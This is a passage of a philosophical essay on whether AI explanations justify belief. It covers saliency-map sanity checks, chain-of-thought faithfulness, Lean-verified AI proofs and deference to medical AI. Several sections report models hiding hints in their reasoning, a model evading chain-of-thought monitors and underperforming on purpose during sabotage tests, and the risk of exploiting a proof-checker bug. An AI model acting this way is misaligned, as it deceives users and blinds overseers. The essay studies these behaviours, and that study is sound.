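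An explanation can also look convincing when the model has learned nothing useful. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, and also trained networks on random labels. Some methods still produced much the same heat maps, which Adebayo and colleagues compare to detecting the edges in a picture, a task that needs no trained model. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods fully passed these tests. For a handwritten zero, many produced a sensible-looking map from a network that could do no better than guess. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) reports other methods that pass the same checks, so the defect is in particular methods rather than heat maps in general.

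The problem has since appeared in newer methods. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar result with a language model whose weights were random. A simple program could still use the model's internal states to predict, with some success, whether sentences from film reviews were positive. The paper recommends also running every analysis on a randomised copy of the network and accepting only what goes beyond the copy's result. It calls this a low bar, because several incompatible explanations may fit a trained network equally well. The patient with high lactate and low blood pressure is a simple example, since either finding alone might have triggered the flag.

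### When does an explanation support an output?

Even a faithful explanation may give a doctor no more reason to believe an output. It supports the output only if it looks plausible to her more often when the output is right than when it is wrong. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 80 per cent of a system's outputs are right. She finds the explanation plausible in 90 per cent of the cases where the output is right and in 60 per cent of those where it is wrong. For 1,000 outputs:

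| | Output right | Output wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation plausible | 720 | 120 | 840 |
| Explanation implausible | 80 | 80 | 160 |

When the doctor finds an explanation plausible, the output has a 720 in 840 chance of being right, so her confidence should rise from 80 to about 86 per cent. When she finds it implausible, her confidence should fall to 50 per cent, so in this example she learns much more from an implausible explanation than from a plausible one. If she found 90 per cent of explanations plausible whether the output was right or wrong, a plausible one would leave her confidence at 80 per cent. Heat maps that trace the edges of any picture are uninformative in this way, as are the rationales of a language model that can write a persuasive one for any answer.

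A hospital could estimate these rates by showing doctors explanations for old cases whose outcomes they do not know. It would have to watch for doctors who call an explanation plausible only because they agree with the diagnosis. Their judgement of the explanation might pass the test but would add nothing to the opinion they already had.

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) measure the value of an explanation by how much it improves someone's decisions. A program computes the explanation from the patient's data and the output, so it adds no new information about the patient. Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal reasoner who has the data and the output, and knows how they relate to the disease, gains nothing from the explanation. If explanations help doctors, it is because doctors don't use all the information in the data on their own.

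Guo and colleagues applied this to chest X-rays and the decision whether to do a biopsy. They scored a biopsy that finds the disease as 1, an unnecessary biopsy as 0 and no biopsy as 0.5. An ideal reasoner who used the patients' data would score about 0.12 higher than one who treated all patients alike. Explanations alone gave only a small part of this gain, and LIME and SHAP gave less than showing the most similar past case. A doctor who read the explanation and ignored the X-ray would therefore lose most of the available information.

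Explanations are most useful when they reveal a fault that the track record hides. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a program that sorted messages from internet discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It correctly classified 94 per cent of the messages held back for testing. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, almost all of them about atheism. The word has nothing to do with atheism, so the test result did not show how well the program would do elsewhere. The explanation therefore defeated any justification for trusting the program that rested on the 94 per cent figure.

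Some beliefs remain unjustified even when the model is reliable and the explanation is faithful. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, point out that a reliable model's predictions match the facts and a faithful explanation matches the model, but neither shows that the model works the way the world does. The network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk was statistically correct, and a faithful explanation would have shown that asthma lowered their scores. Together, these would still not justify concluding that asthma protects people from pneumonia. Oh and Jin accept that reliability can be enough to justify belief in a prediction, and that explanations can suggest hypotheses worth testing. Researchers need evidence from outside the model to establish how a disease works.

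### Would interpretable models be better?

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, people should build interpretable models instead of trying to explain black boxes. She writes that post hoc explanations "must be wrong", because a completely faithful one would be the model itself, making the original unnecessary. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves a version of this claim. If the shortest program that computes an explanation is shorter than any program that computes the model, the explanation and the model must differ for some input.

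But an explanation that is wrong about some patients may be right about this one. Rudin replies that if an explanation model agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong the other 10 per cent, so people can trust neither the explanation nor the black box. This argument is too broad, since it would also rule out any test that is wrong one time in ten. Her point about COMPAS is stronger, because an explanation could be wrong about which features COMPAS used even when their predictions agreed.

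Rudin argues that making a model interpretable often does not reduce its accuracy. The three-rule model predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of these, and the errors are independent, about 73 per cent of defendants will have at least one error in their data. A judge could spot a wrong age in a three-rule model at once. If COMPAS's workings were public, the judge could also see that it leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and so avoid overlooking that factor or counting it twice. When Rudin helped to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms on a fixed set of data differed by at most 1 per cent. The team improved performance much more by interpreting the results and correcting the data.

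These examples involve tables of meaningful facts such as ages and past crimes, and Rudin makes her strongest claims about such data. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues more generally that when outcomes are noisy, many different models predict about equally well, and a large enough set of good models will probably include a simple one. This seems plausible for reoffending, which depends on many things that no file records. The argument is less helpful where a complex model can get nearly everything right and no simple one comes close. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) derives a formal trade-off between the complexity of the environment, the system's performance, and explanations that are both completely faithful and interpretable. The two results are compatible, since a simple model may do well on a hospital's laboratory values while only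 a complex one does well on its X-rays.

A simple kind of model can also become too large to follow. Zerilli distinguishes models that people can take in all at once from those they can inspect only piece by piece. A linear model with thousands of features is of the second kind, and a doctor with five minutes for a patient may get no more from it than from a neural network.

Even a small interpretable model may fail the test of plausibility. The three rules give the same explanation for every young man with the same number of past crimes, whether or not he reoffends, so the explanation does not help to tell right predictions from wrong ones. It does let the judge correct the data and add what the model leaves out. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) also favours interpretability by design for medicine. He finds it more promising than post hoc explanation or reliabilism for making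 sure that models work on new patients and for helping doctors make good decisions with them.

### A defence of post hoc explanations in medicine

Where hospitals do use black-box systems, imperfect explanations may still be better than none. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, 2025) accept that post-hoc explanations only approximate a system's reasoning. But they argue that people rely on human experts' explanations even though these often fail to match how the experts reached their judgements, and they see no reason to hold software to a higher standard.

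A specialist who explains her diagnosis after the fact draws on her knowledge of medicine, so her explanation can be good evidence about the patient even if she reached the diagnosis another way. A SHAP value, by contrast, is a claim about the software: it estimates how much an input contributed to the output. If that claim is false, the doctor may be left with no evidence about the software or the patient.

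Hatherley and colleagues are more convincing when they say that an approximation can help users predict how a system will behave. They cite an experiment in which explanations made people better at predicting how changes to the input would change the output, and another in which radiologists were more accurate with heat maps. A doctor who can predict the software's behaviour has a better idea of how much weight to give its output. Hatherley and colleagues also want hospitals to combine post hoc explanations with "institutional explanations", which cover who designed a system, how they tried to avoid bias and how they worked with the people who would use it. This is sensible, but most of the justification may then come from the evidence that the system is reliable.

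They deny that any single method could solve the black box problem, because it is several problems. One is how a doctor should resolve a disagreement with the software, and here an explanation can be very useful. Suppose she thinks the feverish patient is reacting to a drug, but the software flags him for sepsis, and SHAP attributes most of his score to lactate. She knows that he had a seizure an hour ago, which could have raised his lactate, so she has a good reason to discount the flag. But if the explanation is unfaithful and the software relied mainly on his blood pressure, the seizure is not a good reason to discount it. She can check by rerunning the software with a normal lactate value. If it still flags him, the seizure does not explain the flag.

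## Are the reasons that language models write reasons to believe their answers?

Suppose the hospital replaces its sepsis software with a language model, which answers in prose. For the feverish patient it writes: "Sepsis is likely. Lactate has doubled since this morning and blood pressure is falling. The recent seizure could explain the lactate but not the blood pressure." The doctor can read this as a report of how the model reached its answer, and that report is true only if these findings led to the answer. She can also read it as an argument for sepsis, which is good if the findings are in the chart and point to sepsis.

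The reasons a model writes can support its answer without accurately reporting how it reached that answer, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a model cites falling blood pressure as its reason for answering "sepsis", but gave that answer only because a nurse had typed "?sepsis" in the notes. The report would be false, but the falling blood pressure would still be evidence of sepsis. If the model had instead written "The nurse suspects sepsis, so I do too", the report would be true but the argument would be weak.

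Language models can write their reasons before or after an answer. Reasons written before it are called a chain of thought, and developers use them because the extra steps improve answers to hard questions. A model produces text in small pieces and computes each piece from all the text before it, so its answer can depend on its chain of thought. But the answer doesn't necessarily depend on it, because the model also does a great deal of calculation that it never puts into words. A rationale written after the answer cannot have influenced it, although it may still describe the causes correctly.

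Many users don't see the chain of thought. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) points out that products often hide it, show a summary by a smaller model, or display only a label such as "analysing". A doctor who reads the summary has, at best, a smaller model's account of the original model's account of how it reached its answer.

### Is the text a true report?

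Nobody has a readable record of a model's calculations to compare with its chain of thought. Researchers therefore change something that affects the answer and check whether the chain of thought mentions it, or edit the chain of thought and check whether the answer changes accordingly.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions along with an irrelevant cue. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example was (A). In another, the user mentioned which answer he thought was right. The cues drew the models towards wrong answers, and in the worst case accuracy across 13 kinds of task fell by 36 percentage points. The models usually justified the wrong answer as if it had followed from the question. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported a cued answer, and only one mentioned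 the cue.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut a model's chains of thought short or inserted mistakes into them, then let the model go on to its answer. On some tasks the answer often changed, which suggests that the model had been using the text. On others the answer rarely changed, so the model would probably have given the same one without the text.

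Those models are now obsolete, and developers have since trained "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested two of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a user's suggestion or what looked like a leaked answer key, and examined the cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude's chain of thought mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and R1's in 39 per cent. In another experiment, they trained a model in six settings that rewarded it for choosing wrong answers marked by a hint. It learned to choose them more than 99 per cent of the time, but in five of the settings its chain of thought mentioned the hint in fewer than 2 per cent of cases.

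The nurse's "?sepsis" is a hint of this kind. If it swayed the model but the model's written reasons didn't mention it, the doctor could count the nurse's opinion twice without knowing it.

Planted hints may make the problem look more common than it is. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested models without planting hints. They asked pairs of questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. A model that answers "yes" to both must be wrong at least once, yet it may write a plausible argument each time. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in this way on 13 per cent of the pairs, compared with 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode.

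The two results for Claude are compatible. Chen and colleagues counted omissions among answers that a hint had changed, while Arcuschin and colleagues counted contradictions among all pairs, including the many on which nothing had gone wrong. A doctor needs to know both how often something irrelevant changes the model's answer and how often the text mentions it when that happens. If stray remarks in the notes changed the answer for 20 patients in 1,000, and the text mentioned the remark in a quarter of those cases, she would get 15 misleading reports. That number may be tolerable, but the text would not help her find them.

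Following a hint also takes little calculation, so a model can do it without writing about it. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that a model's written reasoning is more informative when the task is too hard to do without it. In their experiments, models that had to work through a difficult problem in writing struggled to conceal what they were doing. A long dose calculation may therefore be a better report of the model's reasoning than a one-paragraph diagnosis.

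Newer models can be worse in this respect. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that the model's "monitorability has decreased" compared with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well someone who reads the chain of thought can detect what a model is doing. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over its chain of thought than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra could deliberately do badly in a test without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI's more detailed safety document, as quoted by Gizmodo, describes "a substantial decrease" compared with previous models.

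These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade the monitors, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid messages in ordinary-looking text. OpenAI also reports that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. So the results do not show that Astra's account of an ordinary medical question is false, only that a more capable model need not write more revealing text. That may become a greater problem if developers move more of the calculation out of the text. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried about Astra's design, a "looped" network that can reuse the same layers before it writes anything. They were less concerned about Astra itself than that it would set a precedent for models whose reasoning steps nobody could read.

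On this evidence, a mention in a chain of thought is more informative than an omission. If the text mentions the nurse's note, the doctor has reason to suspect that the note affected the answer, but if it doesn't, she has learned little about whether it did. She could find out by deleting the note and running the model again.

### Proofs that a machine has checked

An argument can justify a conclusion without describing how its author reached it. If a mathematician guesses a theorem in a dream and later writes a valid proof, the proof justifies the theorem. The same is true of a valid proof from a language model, provided someone can establish that it is valid.

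Lean, a programming language for mathematics, can establish that a proof is valid. The author writes the theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The kernel applies the same rules whether a professor or a language model wrote the code. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes an extreme case. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture related to the distribution of prime numbers, with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. He offered about 17 million lines of Lean code, which is more than anyone can read. The organisation that develops Lean ran the checker on it and declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day.

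Someone who believes the theorem on this basis has not followed the argument. Her justification is the kind that computational reliabilism describes, but the reliable process is the kernel rather than Claude. The kernel is a much better process to rely on, because it is short and follows fixed rules that programmers can inspect. It is still software and could have faults. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, notes that Lean has had a "soundness bug", a fault that can let a checker accept something false. The post also treats as serious the risk that an AI system rewarded for passing the check might exploit such a bug. Programmers have therefore written versions of the kernel in several languages, since the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them.

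Only some of the mathematics that OpenAI published on 6 October 2026 came with such a check. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that "many" of the proofs come with Lean versions. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the share with a complete Lean certificate at 42 per cent. OpenAI warned that some of the results without one could contain errors. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the company called the manuscripts raw research data.

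OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one and a construction on which the other two depended, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had a Lean version. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports faults in their proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. These 17 manuscripts make up 2.4 per cent of the release, but that figure is not an estimate of the error rate because it includes only faults that people found quickly. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told *Scientific American* that he expected most of the results to be right or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, perhaps serious ones.

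A reader of an unchecked manuscript therefore has to assess the argument herself. An expert who follows every step is justified in believing the result, as she would be if a colleague had written it. But Infobae also reports that one mathematician could not understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems. The pages of reasoning give him little more reason to believe the result than a bare statement that the model had solved the problem. Even an expert who follows a proof may be relying on other results that nobody has confirmed. Leech and colleagues give the example of a 62-page manuscript on Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers, which asks whether an algorithm could decide if any given equation has a solution in fractions. The manuscript's proof depends on two other new results from the same release.

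### Does the code prove what the paper claims?

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the theorem in the code, but it can't check that this matches the theorem stated in English in the paper. According to a passage from the Xena post, quoted on the social network Mastodon by theHigherGeometer (2026), 290 of OpenAI's theorems come with Lean code, and in around 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. According to the post, OpenAI never claimed otherwise. A reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily believe more than the check supports.

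Some theorems are easier than others to compare with their formal statements. One of OpenAI's results is that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a region where mathematicians had been unable to rule them out. Leech and colleagues note that its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function, which leaves little room for a mismatch. A mathematician who knows Lean could check those nine lines and rely on Lean's kernel to check the 199-page proof.

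A result can be credible even when the explanation given for it doesn't match what supports it. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow, as a paper with a version in Lean code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the code did not correspond to the paper. Hansen thinks the code probably does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If the code does contain a solution, people are justified in believing that someone has solved the problem, but the code doesn't assure them that the paper's argument is correct. They would be like the doctor whose patient does have sepsis but whose software has described the wrong reasons.

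Sometimes people dispute what the problem was. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, exists as a rigorous mathematical object. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists compared about a million lines of Lean code with the problem and were satisfied that the code addressed it. But they wrote of the accompanying 1,147-page proof, "we do not claim to fully understand" it. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit of Columbia University objects that the code establishes "existence" only in a weak sense, which the official problem description explicitly excludes unless the proof also shows that the resulting theory has certain further properties. Both sides can accept every line of the code and still disagree about whether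 it proves the theorem that OpenAI announced, and the kernel cannot settle that disagreement.

The physicists' remark also shows that a proof can justify belief without giving understanding. Checking the proof is enough to justify believing the theorem, but a mathematician may also want to know why the theorem is true so that she can use the method elsewhere.

### Citations and fluent arguments

Medicine has no equivalent of a proof assistant's kernel, the program that checks each step of a proof. The closest thing to a checkable step is a citation. Suppose a model cites a trial in which patients with blood pressure and lactate like this patient's did better when they got antibiotics within an hour. The doctor can look it up. If the trial exists and had that result, she has a reason to treat him early that no longer depends on the model. She would have the same reason if a colleague had mentioned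 the trial.

Readers have to look up the sources that a language model cites. In 2023, a New York court fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief with six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The citations looked real, and the lawyers treated that as evidence that the cases existed. An unchecked citation adds no support to a model's claim, and its exact page numbers and dates can make a false claim more convincing.

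A real trial can mislead as well. Its patients may have been much younger than this patient, or the model may have cited the one trial that favours early treatment and left out four that found no benefit. Checking each citation would not reveal the omission. She could search for a systematic review, which is supposed to cover all the relevant trials, or ask the model for evidence against early antibiotics and check that too. A mathematical proof doesn't have this problem, because a valid proof remains valid whatever else mathematicians discover.

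Most clinical reasoning isn't made up of proofs or citations. For example, the model's opening paragraph contains the physiological claim that a recent seizure could explain the lactate but not the falling blood pressure. A specialist can assess this claim from what she knows, but the junior doctor who has forgotten what lactate is can't, however clearly the model writes. He can confirm the figures in the chart but can't judge whether they support the conclusion.

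A language model's explanation for a diagnosis of sepsis should convince a clinician more often when the diagnosis is right than when it is wrong. He could partly test this by asking the model to argue for a drug reaction instead. If it writes an equally persuasive paragraph about the timing of the fever and a new medicine, and he cannot tell which argument is better, then the first paragraph gave him no reason to believe in sepsis beyond the fact that the model had chosen it. That choice may still be good evidence if the model has a good record with such patients, but it is no better than a red warning light from equally reliable software.

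The same test shows why a checked proof is valuable. If the kernel works, nobody can produce a proof of a false theorem that passes, however persuasive their prose. Real trials that support a false claim are somewhat harder to find than trials that support a true one. A language model can write a fluent paragraph for either claim with almost no effort.

Some arguments fall between a proof and a paragraph of prose, and people can check them in part. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes its model's attempts at ten research problems in mathematics and says that correctness is "hard to establish without expert review". A hospital may buy a model because it has too few specialists, but it will still need specialists to review the model's arguments about difficult cases.

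### People rationalise too

In *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages*, Bouzinier, Trifonov and colleagues (2026) question whether human experts explain their decisions more accurately than machines do, as critics of machine-written reasons often assume. They cite research by Nisbett and Wilson and by Mercier and Sperber for the claim that people's reasoning is often justification after the fact, and that experts give plausible accounts of decisions without being aware of the actual causes. If so, they speculate, the difference between authentic human reasoning and a machine's justifications "may be less categorical than it appears".

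Nisbett and Wilson's best-known experiment closely resembles Turpin and colleagues'. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), they describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have affected their choice when the researchers asked. Similarly, the language models that had learned to prefer option (A) explained their answers by discussing the content of the question.

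The similarity gives us reason to trust people's accounts of their own reasons less. When a specialist says that blood pressure convinced her, we should be less sure than we might like that it did. But learning that people's reports are unreliable doesn't make the model's reports more reliable. Hatherley and colleagues saw no reason to hold software to a higher standard than people, but critics can reply that people should meet the higher standard too. Choosing among identical stockings is also a trivial decision, so people's mistakes about why they chose a pair don't show that a specialist with 20 years' experience is equally wrong about why she diagnosed sepsis.

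A reason is no better or worse as an argument because a language model wrote it. "His blood pressure is falling and the seizure can't explain that" is equally good evidence from a person or a model. Mercier and Sperber's theory supports using reasons this way. In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), they argue that people reason mainly to persuade others and to assess other people's arguments. They hold that people are biased and undemanding when they produce reasons but much more critical when they evaluate someone else's, so a group that argues can do better than its members would alone. Arguing can correct for this bias only if the audience is able to find the weak points, as two specialists who disagree about the patient can do for each other and a junior doctor reading a model's paragraph at night cannot.

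Bouzinier and colleagues go further, arguing that trustworthy decision support depends on whether people can verify a system's output, not on whether its reasoning was authentic. They propose a way to check the rules that laboratories use to pick out genetic variants likely to cause disease. Each rule is labelled with the kinds of evidence it may use, and a program rejects any rule that uses other kinds. In their example, a rule selects variants that a database lists as causing disease. An AI system replaces it with a rule that selects variants another program predicts to be damaging. The new rule does better on the training data, but the check rejects it because its label requires clinical evidence, and a computed prediction is not clinical evidence. The check works the same way whether a geneticist or a machine wrote the rule.

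This is useful, but it verifies much less than the Lean kernel does. Bouzinier and colleagues acknowledge that a rule can pass every check and still be bad medicine, for instance because its threshold is wrong. The labels also come from human experts. The researchers reply that it doesn't matter whether those experts deliberated or rationalised, because the program applies the labels mechanically. But if the labels are bad, the program will reject good rules and let bad ones through, so someone has to be able to defend the labels as arguments.

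Checking individual outputs also cannot fully replace true reports of what those outputs depend on. A model may give sound arguments for treating every patient it flags, even if it only flags patients the nurses already suspect need treatment. The hospital would then be wrong to expect it to flag patients the nurses had missed. People deciding how to use a system in future need to know what its answers depend on, and the same is true of a specialist's judgments. This is easier to test in a model. The hospital cannot make a specialist forget a note she has read, but it can delete the nurses' notes from 500 old cases and run the model on them again.

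## When may a professional defer to an AI as to an expert?

Most people would think a junior doctor justified in believing a specialist who tells him whether a patient has sepsis, even if he could not follow her reasons. Suppose the hospital also has a model that diagnoses sepsis more accurately than she does. Whether he may defer to the model too depends on why he is justified in deferring to her.

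### Instrument or witness?

A professional who reads a thermometer relies on an instrument, while one who believes a specialist relies on testimony, the philosophers' term for what people learn from being told. There are two main views of how testimony justifies belief. The first, which goes back to Thomas Reid in the eighteenth century, is that people may believe what others tell them unless they have a reason for doubt. The second, associated with David Hume, is that they also need independent evidence that the speaker is reliable. A tourist who asks a stranger the way to the station may believe the answer by default on Reid's view, but on Hume's she also needs some experience of strangers giving good directions.

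Many philosophers think that testimony requires a speaker who intends to inform hearers and is answerable for what they say. Elizabeth Fricker therefore calls automated announcements of train times fake testimony. A language model cannot vouch for its sentences, and nobody can sensibly blame it for a false one. If the default right to believe depends on answerability, it does not extend to the model. Hume's view applies more easily because it requires evidence of reliability, which we can have about anything that produces sentences. The junior doctor should therefore look for the kind of evidence he would want about an instrument, such as the reliability indicators Durán lists. He needs it for each kind of claim, because a model that diagnoses well may still invent citations.

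*Taking It Not at Face Value* (2024) proposes classifying beliefs by whether the user takes a conversational system's output at face value or treats it as an instrument reading. This classification describes two habits but doesn't establish which is justified. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* recommends reasoning about AI systems as if they were human testifiers, while remembering that this comparison is only a model.

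Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that reliance on deep learning fits neither category. A Geiger counter works because radiation passing through a gas in an electric field sets off a cascade of electrons that the device can measure. People can rely on this kind of physical link without understanding it, as alchemists relied on litmus long before anyone knew about pH. A computer simulation has no such link to the world, but scientists know the mathematical principles it applies. A trained network has no direct physical link to what it predicts, and nobody knows what general rules it has learned, if any.

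Experts differ from both kinds of instrument because they have reasons that others can examine. Even if a network had reasons, nobody could inspect them. In Duede's example of deferring to an expert, a physicist believes a theorem because a respected mathematician has published a proof. The physicist cannot follow the proof, but other mathematicians can. Duede follows the philosopher John Hardwig, who held that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence.

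Duede still thinks scientists can be justified in relying on networks, and he expects experiments on how networks behave to provide a new kind of justification. A new kind may not be necessary, because the junior doctor's chain can end with the statisticians who compared the model's diagnoses with what the patients turned out to have. They have evidence that its answers are usually right, though they cannot tell him why it gave this one. Duede objects that networks with equally good test results can behave very differently in use, so the hospital would also have to test the model on its own patients.

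*AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* (Majszak and Sartori, 2026) suggests that something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert. *AI in Science* (Žliobaitė, 2026) observes that instruments that learn now make inferences that scientists used to make, without being agents in any strong sense. The sepsis model is such an instrument, because it takes in measurements and delivers a diagnosis. It is more useful to ask what a doctor loses when the diagnosis comes from something that is not an agent.

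### Trust and reliance

A professional who defers to an AI may lose the possibility of trust. *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (Koskinen, 2023) uses Annette Baier's distinction between trust, which others can betray, and reliance, which they can only disappoint. A driver whose car will not start is disappointed, but someone whose friend reveals a secret has been betrayed. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) describes trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", such as the other person's goodwill or commitment.

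Philosophers who reject trust in AI argue that software cannot supply this factor. Mark Ryan points out that software has no goodwill. Joshua Hatherley says that we rely on people when we predict what they will do, and trust them when we judge that they ought to do it. Software has no obligations, so he thinks it is a mistake to talk of trusting it. Joanna Bryson adds that such talk could help companies blame their products for the companies' own failures.

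Others defend a weaker notion of trust. Georg Starke and colleagues attribute minimal agency to AI systems by analogy with the Berlin key, which its owner cannot remove from the lock without locking the door. But nobody can hold a key responsible, so this agency seems too weak for trust. Andrea Ferrario and colleagues say that a doctor trusts a system when she relies on it without continuing to monitor it. Durán and Pozzi doubt that this differs from ordinary reliance. Philip Nickel holds that doctors can give a system discretion over some questions, while its developers are obliged to make it work well. Margit Sutrop goes further and says that people really trust only the developers and institutions behind a system.

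The views of Nickel and Sutrop fit the junior doctor's situation best. A specialist who knows he depends on her has a reason to be careful, to admit doubt and to ring back if a new result changes her mind. Her commitment is part of his justification for believing her. A model may also display its uncertainty or issue a correction, but only if people have built it to do so and check that it does. If nobody at the hospital or the vendor has taken on that job, he has less reason to rely on the model than on an equally accurate colleague. Trust in people can also be misplaced. Durán and Pozzi mention Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification.

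Koskinen thinks opaque AI creates a problem that trust in people does not solve. Scientists accept instruments they do not understand as long as some trustworthy person understands them and takes responsibility for them. Nobody fully understands how an opaque system reaches its results, so nobody can do this for it. Someone could still take responsibility for testing the system and stating where it fails, but that person could vouch only for its error rate. They would know no better than the junior doctor whether tonight's diagnosis is one of the errors.

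### Does an authority's judgement replace one's own?

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that the judgement of an epistemic authority, someone better placed to find the truth, should replace a person's own reasons, not just be added to them. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) traces the idea to Joseph Raz's "pre-emption thesis". Suppose a dermatologist tells a patient that his mole is harmless. He may still think it looks odd, but on Zagzebski's view he should give that impression no weight. The main argument for this is that if the dermatologist has a better track record than the patient, letting his impressions overrule her will make him wrong more often.

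Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, rejects the same view of AI systems. An authority may not know everything the user knows, but a system's impressive record can lead users to assume it has already considered their reasons. People can also keep deferring to a bad authority because they have set aside the reasons that would have made them doubt it. Someone who replaces her own grounds with an output that comes without reasons has no grounds she can examine.

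Lange prefers a "total evidence" view, on which the user adds the output to her other evidence. He would have her withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system, as when a hospital uses a model tested on adults for children.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
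- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise she should defer. This is closer to Zagzebski's view than Lange suggests, because in ordinary cases the user's own reasons make no difference to what she believes. In *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, Hexsel reaches a similar position by partly defending Zagzebski's thesis while allowing people to disagree rationally with an authority in a limited range of cases. Much of the dispute is therefore about how wide that range is.

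*Expert Authority and Its Assessment* points out that people can also rely on experts without believing them on their authority. For example, a doctor might order a blood culture because of the model's output while keeping an open mind about whether the patient has sepsis.

### Can medical AI be an authority?

Lange uses Christoph Jäger's definition of an authority. Roughly, an authority for a person is in a substantially better position than she is in some area, and is able and prepared to help her reach her epistemic goals there. She must also correctly believe that the authority meets these conditions. The word "prepared" doesn't fit software well, but Lange thinks authority depends mainly on being reliable and better placed. On this definition, the same model could be an authority for the junior doctor but not for a specialist who is more accurate than the model. Lange expects few current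 systems to meet his standards easily, though he thinks some narrow, clinically validated imaging systems come close.

*Experts or Authorities?*, by Andrea Ferrario, Alberto Termine and Alessandro Facchini, argues that AI systems cannot be experts because they lack the understanding and intellectual abilities that expertise requires. But a doctor who has properly integrated a system into her own thinking can form a hybrid with it that is both an expert and an authority. *New Publication*, a summary of the paper by the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine, says that AI alone can have only weak authority in certain contexts.

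Another objection is that learned models find correlations rather than the causes doctors look for. This matters more for judging what would happen to a patient without treatment, as the case of the pneumonia patients with asthma showed, than for judging whether a patient has sepsis.

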